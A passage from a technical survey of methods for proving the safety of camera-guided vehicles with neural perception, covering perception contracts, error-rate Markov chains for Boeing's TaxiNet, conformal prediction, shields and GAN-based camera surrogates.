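Their method alternates between two programs. The first learns a tree that separates the acceptable pairs of true value and estimate from the unacceptable pairs found so far. The second searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would lead the controller to break the invariant. If it finds one, it adds the pair to the unacceptable ones, and the first program learns a new tree. The loop ends when the search finds no such pair. One of the resulting contracts first tests whether y + θ + d + ψ is at least 0.163,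 where y and θ are the true offset and heading, and d and ψ are the network's estimates of them. It then applies different inequalities depending on the result. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written this contract, and their doubt seems justified.

They report that the contracts also had high precision on new images from simulated drives. The correctness result is slightly weaker than it looks, however, because the solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returned violations that the contract already excluded. When it returned only these false violations, the team accepted the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they had technically not proved it safe in those cases.

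### Shrinking the conditions until the proof succeeds

Some networks perform so badly in certain conditions that no correct contract can cover those conditions, so they have to be excluded. *Refining Perception Contracts* automates this exclusion for an aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and follows a 3° slope at 10 m/s. A network finds known points of the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position, yaw and pitch. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a sequence of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The study varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

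Here the team fits both the centre and the radius of the contract to data, using ordinary regression for the centre and quantile regression for the radius. Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share of the data points lie below. The team aimed for a contract that contains at least 90% of the estimates. They needed about 34,500 images to establish this to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, and they used 40,000.

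An algorithm called DaRePC then tests correctness by replacing the camera and network with the contract and computing a sound over-approximation of the reachable set. If this set stays inside the boxes, the algorithm returns the contract with its range of conditions. If part of the set is outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and fits a new contract to the remaining images. Removing the worst images shrinks the radius and therefore the reachable set. If the whole set is outside a box at some moment, the algorithm returns a counterexample. It always keeps one nominal condition in which the aircraft lands safely. The study proves that the search ends if the contract converges to the network's actual output as the conditions narrow and the system is not exactly on the border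 between safe and unsafe.

The remaining conditions form an operational design domain, the stated range in which a system is meant to be safe. For landing, this range was irregular. The algorithm removed most of the very dim and very bright settings, but it also removed a region of nearly normal brightness with the sun at 14° to 23° from the runway, because glare hid the runway points. In dimmer light, the same sun angle helped the network. A designer who tested brightness and sun angle separately could have missed both effects. As with the shadow in Boeing's taxiing system, the search could find the glare only because someone had included sun angle in the list of conditions.

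The same study applied the method to a drone flying through a sequence of gates. The team generated the drone's images with a learned 3D model of their laboratory and varied the fog and light.

| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Target for conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Refinements before the proof succeeded | 12 | 23 |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
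| Safe runs inside the conditions found | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside those conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the method finds a real boundary, since the removed conditions were mostly dangerous and not just hard to analyse. But thirty safe landings in thirty runs is a small sample, compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of nearly 10%. One of the thirty runs also left the computed reachable set, so the network did not always conform.

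Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extended the landing work from staying safe to converging on the intended path. Their contracts use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired behaviour that must decrease as the system runs. M must be narrow enough that the function decreases for every estimate it permits. The team tested the contracts on rendered images and on Google Earth images, which look more like what an aircraft's camera would record.

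### Deriving the requirement without the network

All the contracts above start from the errors of a particular network. Păsăreanu and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, instead calculate what the rest of the system requires of any network.

For the stop-sign car at 10 m/s with its original threshold, every estimate is harmless if the true distance is at least 11.41 m, because the car is free to accelerate or brake. If the true distance is less, every estimate below 11.41 m is harmless, because it makes the car brake. Requiring only that estimates be harmless in this sense is the weakest assumption about perception that preserves the proof. A network can satisfy it and still measure distance very inaccurately. For example, an estimate of 3 m for a sign 80 m away is safe, although the car would make little progress.

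In larger systems, a program has to find the assumption. According to Mitra and colleagues, the method models the vehicle and controller as a finite graph of states and transitions, and replaces the camera, network and surroundings with a component that may return any estimate in any state. Many runs of this model end in a violation. The program then derives a second graph describing all the sequences of estimates that keep the system safe.

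Suppose an aircraft can be in one of five positions across a runway. It starts in the middle and moves one position left whenever the network places it right of the centre, and one position right whenever the network places it left of the centre. Three "right" estimates in a row take it off the left edge, but two followed by a "left" do not. The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft on the runway is that the numbers of "right" and "left" estimates never differ by more than two. This condition depends only on the estimates, so the aircraft can check it while taxiing. Păsăreanu and colleagues obtain run-time monitors by restricting the assumption to estimated values in this way. A real aircraft's commands don't exactly determine its position, so a real monitor has to reject more sequences of estimates than this one.

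The main advantage is that the assumption exists before the network does and can serve as a requirement for training and testing it. The drawback is that the assumption has to fit into a finite graph, which means dividing positions and angles into coarse steps. For continuous systems, Astorga and colleagues doubt that anyone could write the largest correct contract in a reasonable logic, so they settle for a smaller one that fits the network's data.

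### Controllers and shields that allow for error

A designer can also build the error bound into the controller. One common tool is a control barrier function, a function B of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the states the system should stay in. If B never falls faster than αB per second, for some chosen rate α, it can approach zero but cannot cross it. For the car, B = d − v²/2b works. This is the distance that would be left over if the car braked now. With acceleration a, which is negative when the car brakes, B falls at a rate of v(1 + a/b), so the controller must keep

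v(1 + a/b) ≤ αB.

Dean and colleagues developed a version for uncertain positions, the measurement-robust control barrier function, which Miao and colleagues describe as a way to find safe commands by optimisation. It requires the inequality to hold for every state consistent with the estimate. If the distance may be 2 m shorter than estimated, the right-hand side becomes α(B − 2), with B computed from the estimate. Take v = 10 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second. At an estimated 22 m, perfect perception would allow an acceleration of 1 m/s², but the robust condition allows none. At an estimated 15 m, the required braking rises from 2.5 to 3.5 m/s². The car slows earlier and more smoothly than under a rule that only permits or forbids acceleration. In general, the error also makes the effect of each command uncertain, so the safety margin grows with the size of the command. The theory assumes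 a known error bound, which somebody still has to obtain for the actual camera.

Shields apply the same division of labour to learned controllers. A shield is a small verified program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could be unsafe. In FOSSIL, the template-matching algorithm for Road Runner, the learned controller can use everything in the image, while the shield uses only the positions of the matched objects. The proof covers the shield, so the learned controller needs no verification. VSRL (verifiably safe reinforcement learning), a later method by Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, replaces template matching with a trained object detector, which can handle more varied images.

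Both methods assume that the extracted positions satisfy a contract. But a detector can miss an object altogether, and no error bound in metres describes that failure. Miao and colleagues show a simulated scene in bad weather in which the detector misses the car ahead. For the car at the stop sign, missing the sign is equivalent to estimating an infinite distance, which violates both the 2 m and the 10% contracts.

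### Conformance is tested, not proved

All of these methods prove the system correct assuming the network's outputs stay within a contract, but they only test that assumption. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, an earlier version of the lane-keeping study, acknowledges that the hard part is now proving that the contract contains the network's outputs, rather than verifying the network, and does not attempt that proof.

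Better network verifiers would not close the gap, because the true state appears in neither the network's input nor its output. For the 10% contract, a verifier would have to prove that every image taken 12 m from the sign produces an estimate between 10.8 and 13.2 m, and nobody can define that set of images. Astorga and colleagues compare the true state to a ghost variable, a quantity that appears in a program's specification but never in the program. In ordinary software, a proof can track a ghost variable's value through the code, but here the true state is connected to the network only through physical factors such as the camera and the weather, which the proof cannot track.

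Astorga and colleagues accept that conformance can never be proved, but argue that the contract is still valuable. It gives the network a precise specification, which it lacked before, and engineers can test the network against it with recorded or synthetic images wherever they know the true state. Such a test is also stricter than checking whether the vehicle stays safe. Suppose the stop-sign car, with its threshold raised for the 10% contract, is 11 m from the sign at 5 m/s, and the network returns 13 m. The car stays safe, because at that speed it could accelerate safely from 3.21 m. A test that looks only for overshoots would therefore miss the error, but a test against the contract would catch it, because the contract permits at most 12.1 m. The error matters because at 10 m/s the same estimate would carry the car over the line. The contract also gives people who search for harmful images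 a definite target.

Such tests need the true state, which comes from special sensors or a simulator and is not available to a vehicle on the road. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications (2023)* therefore learns the inverse map, from an estimate to a set of possible true values, which the controller can use while driving.

The reply makes a convincing case for contracts as an engineering tool, but a much weaker case that the vehicle has been proved safe. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as a probability of safety, because nobody knows how the test images relate to those the vehicle will meet. Even if the two sets of images matched perfectly, too few estimates have conformed so far for the theorem to apply, since it requires every estimate to lie inside the contract. The thirty simulated landings produced about 1,000 estimates each, of which 98.6%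 conformed. If the misses were independent, only about one landing in a million would stay inside the contract throughout. Real misses probably cluster, which would make the true share higher, but the proof still does not explain why all thirty landings were safe. More likely, the controller recovered from occasional bad estimates, and a contract that forbids such estimates cannot account for that recovery.

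## Using measured error rates in place of worst-case bounds

An analysis based on error rates can cover a network that sometimes breaks its contract, as the network in the landing study did. It measures how often each kind of error occurs, accounts for how the controller recovers from harmless errors, and computes the probability that the vehicle becomes unsafe.

There is a strong case for using measured error rates, because every learned perception module makes errors, and a worst-case bound that covers the rarest and largest of them is usually too wide to prove anything. The camera also adds randomness, since the picture from a given spot varies with the light. Mitra and colleagues therefore call probabilistic techniques perhaps the most natural ones for this problem. Engineers already quote failure rates for brakes and engines, and a regulator could compare a computed failure rate for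 a camera-guided aircraft with a target. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* points out that a contract gives no measure of safety once the network violates it.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. These come from a confusion matrix, which developers routinely compute to count how many test images of each true class a network assigned to each class.

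The method begins by dividing the state into a small number of bins. For each bin s, engineers run the network on labelled images taken there and count how often it returns each estimate ŝ. The probability of that estimate is

P(ŝ | s) = C(s, ŝ) / C(s),

where C(s, ŝ) is the count and C(s) is the number of images from bin s. With g for the controller and f for the dynamics, as before, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

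P(s → s′) = the sum of P(ŝ | s) over all estimates ŝ for which f(s, g(ŝ)) = s′.

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM then computes the probability that the chain reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps. As with contracts, the size of the network doesn't affect this computation.

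Suppose an aircraft can be on the centreline, to one side of it, or off the taxiway. The controller goes straight if the network reports "centre", and otherwise steers one position away from the reported side. In 1,000 test images from the centreline, the network reports "centre" 900 times and a side 100 times. In 1,000 images from either side, it reports the correct side 800 times, the centre 190 times and the opposite side 10 times.

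An aircraft on the centreline therefore stays there with probability 0.9 and drifts to a side with probability 0.1. From a side, it returns to the centre with probability 0.8, stays there with probability 0.19, and steers off the taxiway with probability 0.01. Repeated multiplication gives the following chances.

| Moves | Centre | Side | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
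| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 89% | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 79.8% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

The aircraft can leave the taxiway only if the network reports that it is on the opposite side from its true position. Confusing the centre with the sides, however often, would never be enough by itself, so the network's overall accuracy does not determine this result.

### The analysis of Boeing's taxiing network

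Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, a neural network for taxiing aircraft, using 11,108 images from Boeing, which developed the network. They divided the offset from the centreline into five bins, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into three: pointing left, roughly straight, and pointing right. An offset above 8 m or a heading beyond 35° counted as an error.

The network chose the correct bin for the offset in 62% of the images and for the heading in 70%. It recognised 95.7% of left-pointing headings but only 51.6% of right-pointing ones, which the team thinks may be due to the position of the camera. It confused the two sides of the centreline in only 8 images, but it read 10.7% of the right-pointing headings as left-pointing.

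That last error matters most at the start of a run, when the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. The published probabilities give a 26.6% chance that the first command turns it right, mostly because the network misclassifies 30.4% of straight headings as left-pointing. That turn leaves the aircraft right of the centreline and pointing right. If the network again reports a left-pointing heading and also places the aircraft on the centreline, the controller turns it further right, past the 35° limit. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 1% chance that this happens within two moves. Within three moves, the chance is 1.7% for excessive heading and 0.9% for leaving the taxiway.

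These figures describe a coarse model in which one move can shift the aircraft by a whole 3.2 m bin, which a real aircraft at taxiing speed would not do. The analysis is more useful for showing which confusions cause trouble. It is also fast, taking PRISM less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

The team also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they trained decision trees to find patterns of neuron values associated with errors above 1 m or 5°. In one pattern, neuron 85 in one layer is below −0.998, neuron 50 in the next is below 3.31, and several similar conditions hold. If an image matches a pattern, the aircraft takes another picture, and after a set number of consecutive rejections it aborts.

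The guard rejected 18% of the images. On the rest, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the share of right-pointing headings read as left-pointing fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. In the model, this improves safety by reducing the chance of an error within two moves from about 1% to 0.4%, though the calculation depends on how the model treats repeated images.

### How far the counts can be trusted

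A confusion matrix contains estimates from a finite sample. In the three-state example, 10 fatal reports in 1,000 images give a 95% confidence interval of 0.48% to 1.8% for the true rate. Even if all the other entries are exact, the chance of leaving the taxiway within 100 moves could be anywhere from 5% to 18%. If the tests had found no fatal reports, the chain would give a failure probability of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would make the failure probability about 3%.

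Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute a confidence interval for the whole system's failure probability from the counts. FACT could not analyze horizons longer than 4 (three moves in their model) within two hours. To reach that horizon, they removed every transition with a count of zero. In the one case where they could run the analysis with and without those transitions, removing them made very little difference, but the example above shows why removing them is risky in general.

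A more scalable solution is to use an interval Markov decision process, which keeps every transition probability as an interval, and have the model checker search for the worst values inside the intervals. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle. To give 95% confidence that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the allowed 5% chance of error is divided among the bins. With 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75% confidence.

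They also point out that grouping images by distance introduces an error that more data does not remove. Their simulated detector finds an obstacle with probability 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m. The average over a bin from 30 to 40 m is about 50%, and with enough images the confidence interval around that average excludes the true probabilities at both ends of the bin. They therefore fit a smooth curve to the detection rate and widen each bin's confidence interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

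In their test, the car started 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The range computed from the widened intervals contained the true probability of safety for every bin width they tried, whereas the range from the ordinary intervals did so only for very small bins. The test favors the method because the simulated detector followed exactly the type of curve they fitted. Applying the theorem to a real detector requires assuming that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does.

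The conclusion of such an analysis contains two probabilities. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) combines them in a nested guarantee, for example that, with 95% confidence that the sample was not misleading, a run on the taxiway is safe with a probability of at least 99%.

Error rates can also serve as requirements. Mitra and colleagues describe PACTI, a tool that derives a requirement on the perception module's confusion matrix from a minimum probability of safe operation. The module may make occasional errors that violate the system's safety property, as long as the system still meets that minimum probability.

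### A separate chain for each condition

A confusion matrix averages over the conditions in the images used to build it. Mitra and colleagues report that other researchers split the matrix by distance for object detectors, whose performance may vary with distance. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* splits the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network classified its heading as left in 621 dark images and as straight in 499.

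The study used one Markov chain for each condition, joined in sequence. The aircraft taxied for two periods of 20 steps each. It had at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and otherwise started in the worst possible state.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
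| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure of 30.7% is inaccurate for both bright and dark runs. A regulator who saw only that figure would not learn that the system is about eighteen times as likely to fail in the dark as in bright light.

The study also covers runs of unknown length in changing light. Suppose that whenever a 20-step period starts with the aircraft's position meeting some condition, the probability of an error during the period is at most r, and if no error occurs, the position meets the condition again at the end. The probability of an error in k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, regardless of the order of bright and dark periods. For bright light alone, the team proved this with r = 1%, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten periods. For any mixture of bright and dark, they needed r = 30.6%, which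 gives a bound of 97%. They advise treating the absolute numbers with caution because the models are so abstract. The contrast between the conditions seems more reliable than any single number.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into an error bound without bins or a Markov chain. In its simplest version, split conformal prediction, engineers set aside n labelled images that played no part in training and record the network's error on each. For an allowed miss rate δ, they take

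q = the k-th smallest of the n errors, where k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The error on a new image is then at most q with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With 99 images and δ = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 m, the true distance lies within 1.8 m of the estimate with at least 95% probability. For the car at the stop sign, this margin would raise the threshold for acceleration at 10 m/s from 11.41 m to 13.21 m. When the network returns a class instead of a number, the same procedure yields a set of classes that contains the right one with the chosen probability.

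If the new image is of the same kind as the 99 calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. This argument requires no knowledge of the network or the shape of its errors, but the errors must be exchangeable, which means that the calibration errors and the new error would be just as likely in any other order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but successive frames from a single drive usually aren't, because the light and scenery change slowly.

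The guarantee is also an average over all images. Suppose 10% of the images come from the last 15 m before the sign. A bound that holds for every distant image but only half of the near ones still has 95% coverage, even though all the misses occur where the car has to decide whether to brake. Contracts that vary with the state avoided this problem. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waite and colleagues have developed conformal bounds that also vary with the state and are tighter than a single bound.

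### From one image to a whole run

A bound that fails on 5% of images fails about five times in a run of 100 images. If the failures were independent, only 0.6% of runs would have none. The standard way to keep the chance of any failure in a run to at most 5% is to use a union bound. The chance that at least one of 100 events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. The chance of failure on each image can then be at most 5% / 100 = 0.05%.

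This takes a lot of data when δ is small. The formula for q works only if k is no larger than n, which requires n ≥ 1/δ − 1. That is 19 images for δ = 5% and 1,999 for δ = 0.05%. With exactly 1,999 images in the second case, k is also 1,999, so the bound equals the largest error in the sample, and one image with an unusually large error can make it useless.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division. Engineers record n complete runs, take the largest error in each, and apply the formula to those n numbers. The resulting bound holds at every step of a new run with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5%, 19 runs are enough in principle, and 99 runs would let the team disregard the four worst. Nineteen runs of 100 steps contain 1,900 images, so the amount of data is similar. The advantage is that frames within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable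 with one another.

The sampled unit can even be a vehicle's whole environment, drawn at random from a distribution of possible environments. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes a method for this case that uses conformal prediction to adjust an existing perception system so that a given controller completes its task.

Whole-run calibration has a practical difficulty, because the bound affects the runs. A car with a larger error margin brakes earlier, so it visits different states and takes different pictures from the car that supplied the calibration data. Strictly, the new runs are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

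### Shields and barrier functions with conformal bounds

The same difficulty affects the conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues. They begin with an ordinary shield for an agent that perceives its state perfectly. This shield permits an action in a given state only if the agent can afterwards keep its chance of failing in the near future below a limit λ. They then replace the network's single estimate of the state with a conformal set of states and permit only the actions that the shield allows in every state of the set. If the set contains both "far left" and "far right", the shield may permit only a right turn in the first state and only a left turn in the second, which leaves the agent with no permitted action.

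They tested the shield on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that followed the centreline of a taxiway in place of an aircraft. They collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them for calibration, and analysed runs of up to 30 steps with PRISM. They compared their shield with the ordinary shield, which used the network's single estimates.

The conformal shield generally lowered the chance of failure. At 95% coverage, the robot also completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the conformal sets were larger, and the robot got stuck much more often and completed fewer runs. Getting stuck is much better than leaving a taxiway, because the aircraft can stop or call a human operator, but a system that is usually stuck isn't very useful.

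The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. The calibration images came from an unshielded robot choosing actions at random, so they don't match the images the shielded robot receives. Scarbro and colleagues propose recalibrating with data from the shielded robot, and they leave a proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work. Their existing theorem assumes perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck, and it bounds the chance of failing within k steps by 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ. At the settings they tested, λ = 10% and 30 steps, that bound is 96%, which provides almost no assurance.

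Conformal bounds fit more directly into control barrier functions, because they can supply the known limit on perception error that the robust version requires. If the 2 m error assumed for the stop-sign car is a 95% bound, the required braking stays the same, and the safety inequality holds with a probability of at least 95% at any one moment.

*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) measures how much the value of the barrier inequality differs between the estimated state and the true state, so a perception error counts only as far as it changes the safety condition. Adaptive conformal prediction updates the bound during operation, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a series of successes. It can handle data that are not exchangeable, but it controls only the long-run share of misses, so it does not rule out a crash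 on the first miss. For guarantees over whole runs, Scarbro and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues, who combine barrier functions with conformal bounds that hold jointly at all times.

### When one cause produces many errors

The Markov chain relies on the strong assumption that the estimate at each step is a new draw that depends only on the present state. This treats the sky and sunlight as if they were new at every step. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Peper and colleagues likewise redraw the environment at each time step.

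Suppose a car brakes in time unless its detector misses an obstacle three frames in a row, and the detector misses 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If they all come from one cause, such as fog that hides the obstacle on 1% of days, the chance is 1%, or 10,000 times as high. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, and a larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around that 1%.

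The three-state aircraft example shows the effect in a full chain. Suppose that 20% of days are dark and that all the errors occur on those days. On a dark day, the network classifies half of the images from the centreline correctly. When the aircraft is on one side, the network reports the centre 95% of the time and the opposite side 5% of the time. Averaged over all days, these error rates match the original matrix exactly. But the aircraft never fails on a bright day and almost always leaves the taxiway within 100 moves on a dark one. The overall chance of failure within 100 moves is therefore about 20%, compared with 10.3% for the single chain. Over three moves, it is 1.2% instead of 0.2%.

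Assuming that errors are independent is sometimes cautious. If a single miss is enough to cause a crash, independent misses at a rate of 1% per frame give a 63% chance of a crash over 100 frames, whereas misses that all occur together on 1% of days give only a 1% chance. But designers build control loops to recover from single errors, so most of the remaining failures require several errors in a row. For those failures, assuming independence is dangerous because it underestimates the risk when errors cluster.

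Treating each picture as an independent draw also makes the run-time guard look better than it is. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so under this assumption the probability of ten rejections in a row is about one in 30 million. But if glare caused the first rejection, a picture taken moments later will probably be rejected too, and the real aircraft would abort much more often than the model predicts.

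The literature has two good ways to handle dependence between errors. One is to model each condition separately. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* uses separate chains for bright and dark conditions, which removes the dependence that lighting causes, and its bound holds for any order of conditions, including a run that stays dark throughout. But someone has to identify the conditions first, and within each one the chain still draws every error independently. If dirt on the lens also affects the errors and nobody sorted the images by it, the chain misses the dependence that dirt causes.

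The other approach is to calibrate on whole runs, which doesn't require a list of causes. Three misses from one patch of fog are then correctly counted as part of one bad run. However, the number of runs now limits the guarantee, and runs are much harder to collect than images. To bound the chance of failure at one run in 10,000, the formula requires at least 9,999 recorded runs, all exchangeable with future runs and with the true state known at every step. If none of 99 recorded drives includes fog, they provide no information about fog, however many images they contain.

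## Modelling the camera so that the whole loop can be checked

Contracts and error rates replace both the camera and the network, and only test data link the replacement to real images. Engineers can instead replace only the camera with a perception surrogate, a geometric or learned model that produces images from states, and keep the real network in the analysis.

With G for the surrogate and N for the perception module, the loop becomes

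x′ = f(x, g(N(G(x, z)))).

Here z is a short list of latent variables, which represent whatever affects the image apart from the state. Every function in this line has a formula, so a verifier can treat perception and control as one function of a few variables. For the taxiing aircraft, N alone has 128 inputs, but N and G together have only p, θ and perhaps two latents. Splitting each input's range in half gives 2¹²⁸ pieces for N alone and 16 for N and G together. The tools that compute reachable sets for controllers with few inputs then work without modification.

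The verifier works out the network's errors for every image the camera model G can produce, so a proof of this kind doesn't assume that the network stays within a contract or that its errors are independent. If G can produce a misleading image at every step, the analysis covers a run in which every image is misleading. But the proof holds only for images that G can produce, so G has to resemble the camera and still be simple enough to analyse.

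### Cameras described by geometry

In a simple scene, G can come from the geometry of a pinhole camera, in which all light passes through a single point. An object X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears FX/Z pixels from the centre of the picture, where F depends on the lens. If F = 200 and a stop sign 0.75 m wide is straight ahead, its right edge appears 6.25 pixels from the centre at a distance of 12 m and 7.5 pixels at 10 m. Along the row of pixels through the centre of the picture, only two pixels on the right side change as the car covers those 2 m. The sign fills at least a quarter of the seventh pixel from the centre and at most half of the eighth. A verifier can therefore write down the whole set of images for that stretch.

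NNLander-VeriF (2022) is a framework for aircraft that land by camera. It represents a pinhole camera as a neural network, so that one tool can analyse the camera and controller together. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Estornell, Jung and Everett say that it provides formal guarantees over a continuous range of camera positions, but allows only one kind of change to the picture, a rotation combined with a shift.

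Other geometric work uses image-invariant regions, which are sets of states from which the camera takes the same picture. If each pixel takes the colour at its centre, the row across the stop sign stays the same from 10 m to about 11.5 m. One run of the network then gives its output for the whole interval, without computing bounds. However, each additional edge in the scene cuts the regions into smaller pieces.

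Estornell and colleagues let several objects move in different ways. They divide a scene into parts, give each part its own rotation or shift as a function of the state, and paste the parts back together. For one object on a background, each pixel is

(1 − α) × background + α × object,

where α is 1 where the object covers the pixel, 0 where it doesn't, and something in between at the edges. Their hardest example is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. The upper link rotates about a fixed point. The lower link rotates too, and also shifts with the end of the upper one. An existing tool, DeepG, bounds every pixel of each part by linear functions of its rotation and shift. A version of the bound propagation used for networks alone then handles the pasting, the controller and the dynamics.

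The images have up to 100 × 100 colour pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding one set of Acrobot images at that size takes about 26 seconds, and a set for a simple pendulum takes about four seconds. The reachable sets are useful for several steps but become looser over time, and they are generally looser for larger images. The guarantee is strong here because the simulator draws a few rigid shapes on a plain background, so the geometric description leaves almost nothing out. A street scene would need a mask and a motion for every visible object, and Estornell and colleagues list the need to break a scene into such parts as a limitation of their method.

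### A generator learned from runway pictures

Katz and colleagues learned G from examples instead of describing the scene by hand. They took 10,000 pictures in the X-Plane simulator along a 200 m stretch of runway, at random offsets up to 11 m and headings up to 30°, and reduced each one to the 8 × 16 grey pixels that the taxiing network takes as input. They used these to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a state and two latents into an image. The discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from the simulator's, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The latents are meant to cover variation in the aircraft's distance along the runway.

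The verification tool needed plain layers of ReLU neurons, but the best generators use convolutional layers. The team therefore trained a smaller generator, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the large one, which is called distillation. They also tried training the small generator directly against the discriminator, but that version seemed to produce only views of the gaps between the centreline dashes. This failure, called mode collapse, is common in GANs, and a proof based on that generator would not have covered the missing views.

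The team then divided the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the latents, and the team used the equations of motion to convert these into a box of possible next states. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for cells where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn. From all starting points within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of its direction, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to an invariant set near the centre.

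### Measuring what the generator misses

The proof would be of little use if the generator left out many of the pictures that the simulator produces. Katz and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of training images that the generator can reproduce approximately. For each training image o taken in state s, they computed

distance = the smallest value of ‖G(s, z) − o‖ over all latents z,

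where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of pixel values. The verification tool can solve this problem too. Recall at a limit r is the share of training images whose distance is at most r. The distilled generator did clearly better than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, in a state near the limit of the range.

The generator often produced strange artefacts when a latent was close to −1 or 1, so the team restricted both latents to between −0.8 and 0.8 for the proof. This removed 36% of the latent square but did not significantly reduce recall.

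Recall is useful for comparing generators, but it doesn't extend a proof to the images that the generator misses. A distance of 1 can mean that one pixel changed from black to white, or that all 128 pixels changed by about 23 grey levels out of 255, and these changes may affect the steering very differently. Strictly, the theorem covers only images at distance zero, unless the verifier also allows some pixel noise around each generated image. Katz and colleagues leave that to future work. Recall also can't reveal conditions that are absent from the training images. All of their training images came from the same short stretch of runway, and they name other weather and other times of day as a next step.

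### Analysing several steps at once

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, trace the excess in Katz and colleagues' reachable sets to two causes. One-step error arises when the analysis bounds the steering angle without tracking which state produced it, as in the earlier example where the box paired the largest heading with the smallest correction. Multi-step error arises because the analysis rounds each reachable set outwards to whole cells and starts the next step from all of those cells.

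To reduce one-step error, they made the equations of motion part of the network that the verifier analyses, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. This failed at first for the aircraft, because the verifier's early bounds on the steering angle were so wide that the tangent in the equations became infinite. They then switched to a tool that computes the network's exact output sets, and approximated the motion by a linear function plus an error term.

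Unrolling reduces multi-step error by chaining several rounds of camera, controller and motion into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end. From one starting cell, Katz and colleagues' method reaches 55 cells after two steps. Including the motion in the network lowers this to 40, and unrolling both steps lowers it to 25. The final invariant set shrinks from 661 cells to 240. But each additional step adds another copy of the network and another pair of latents. Analysing all the taxiing cells took 51 hours one step at a time and 3,955 hours with two steps unrolled.

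The smaller sets can allow a proof that would otherwise fail. When the team doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could still show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

### Stopping behind a parked car

Cai and colleagues also introduced a benchmark that later work has adopted. A car approaches a stopped vehicle and must stop before the distance between them, d, reaches zero. The state consists of d, up to 60 m, and the car's speed v, up to 30 m/s. A network estimates d from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and the controller uses this estimate and the true speed to choose a braking force 20 times a second. They divided the states into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and replaced the camera with a GAN that generates the image from d and four latent variables.

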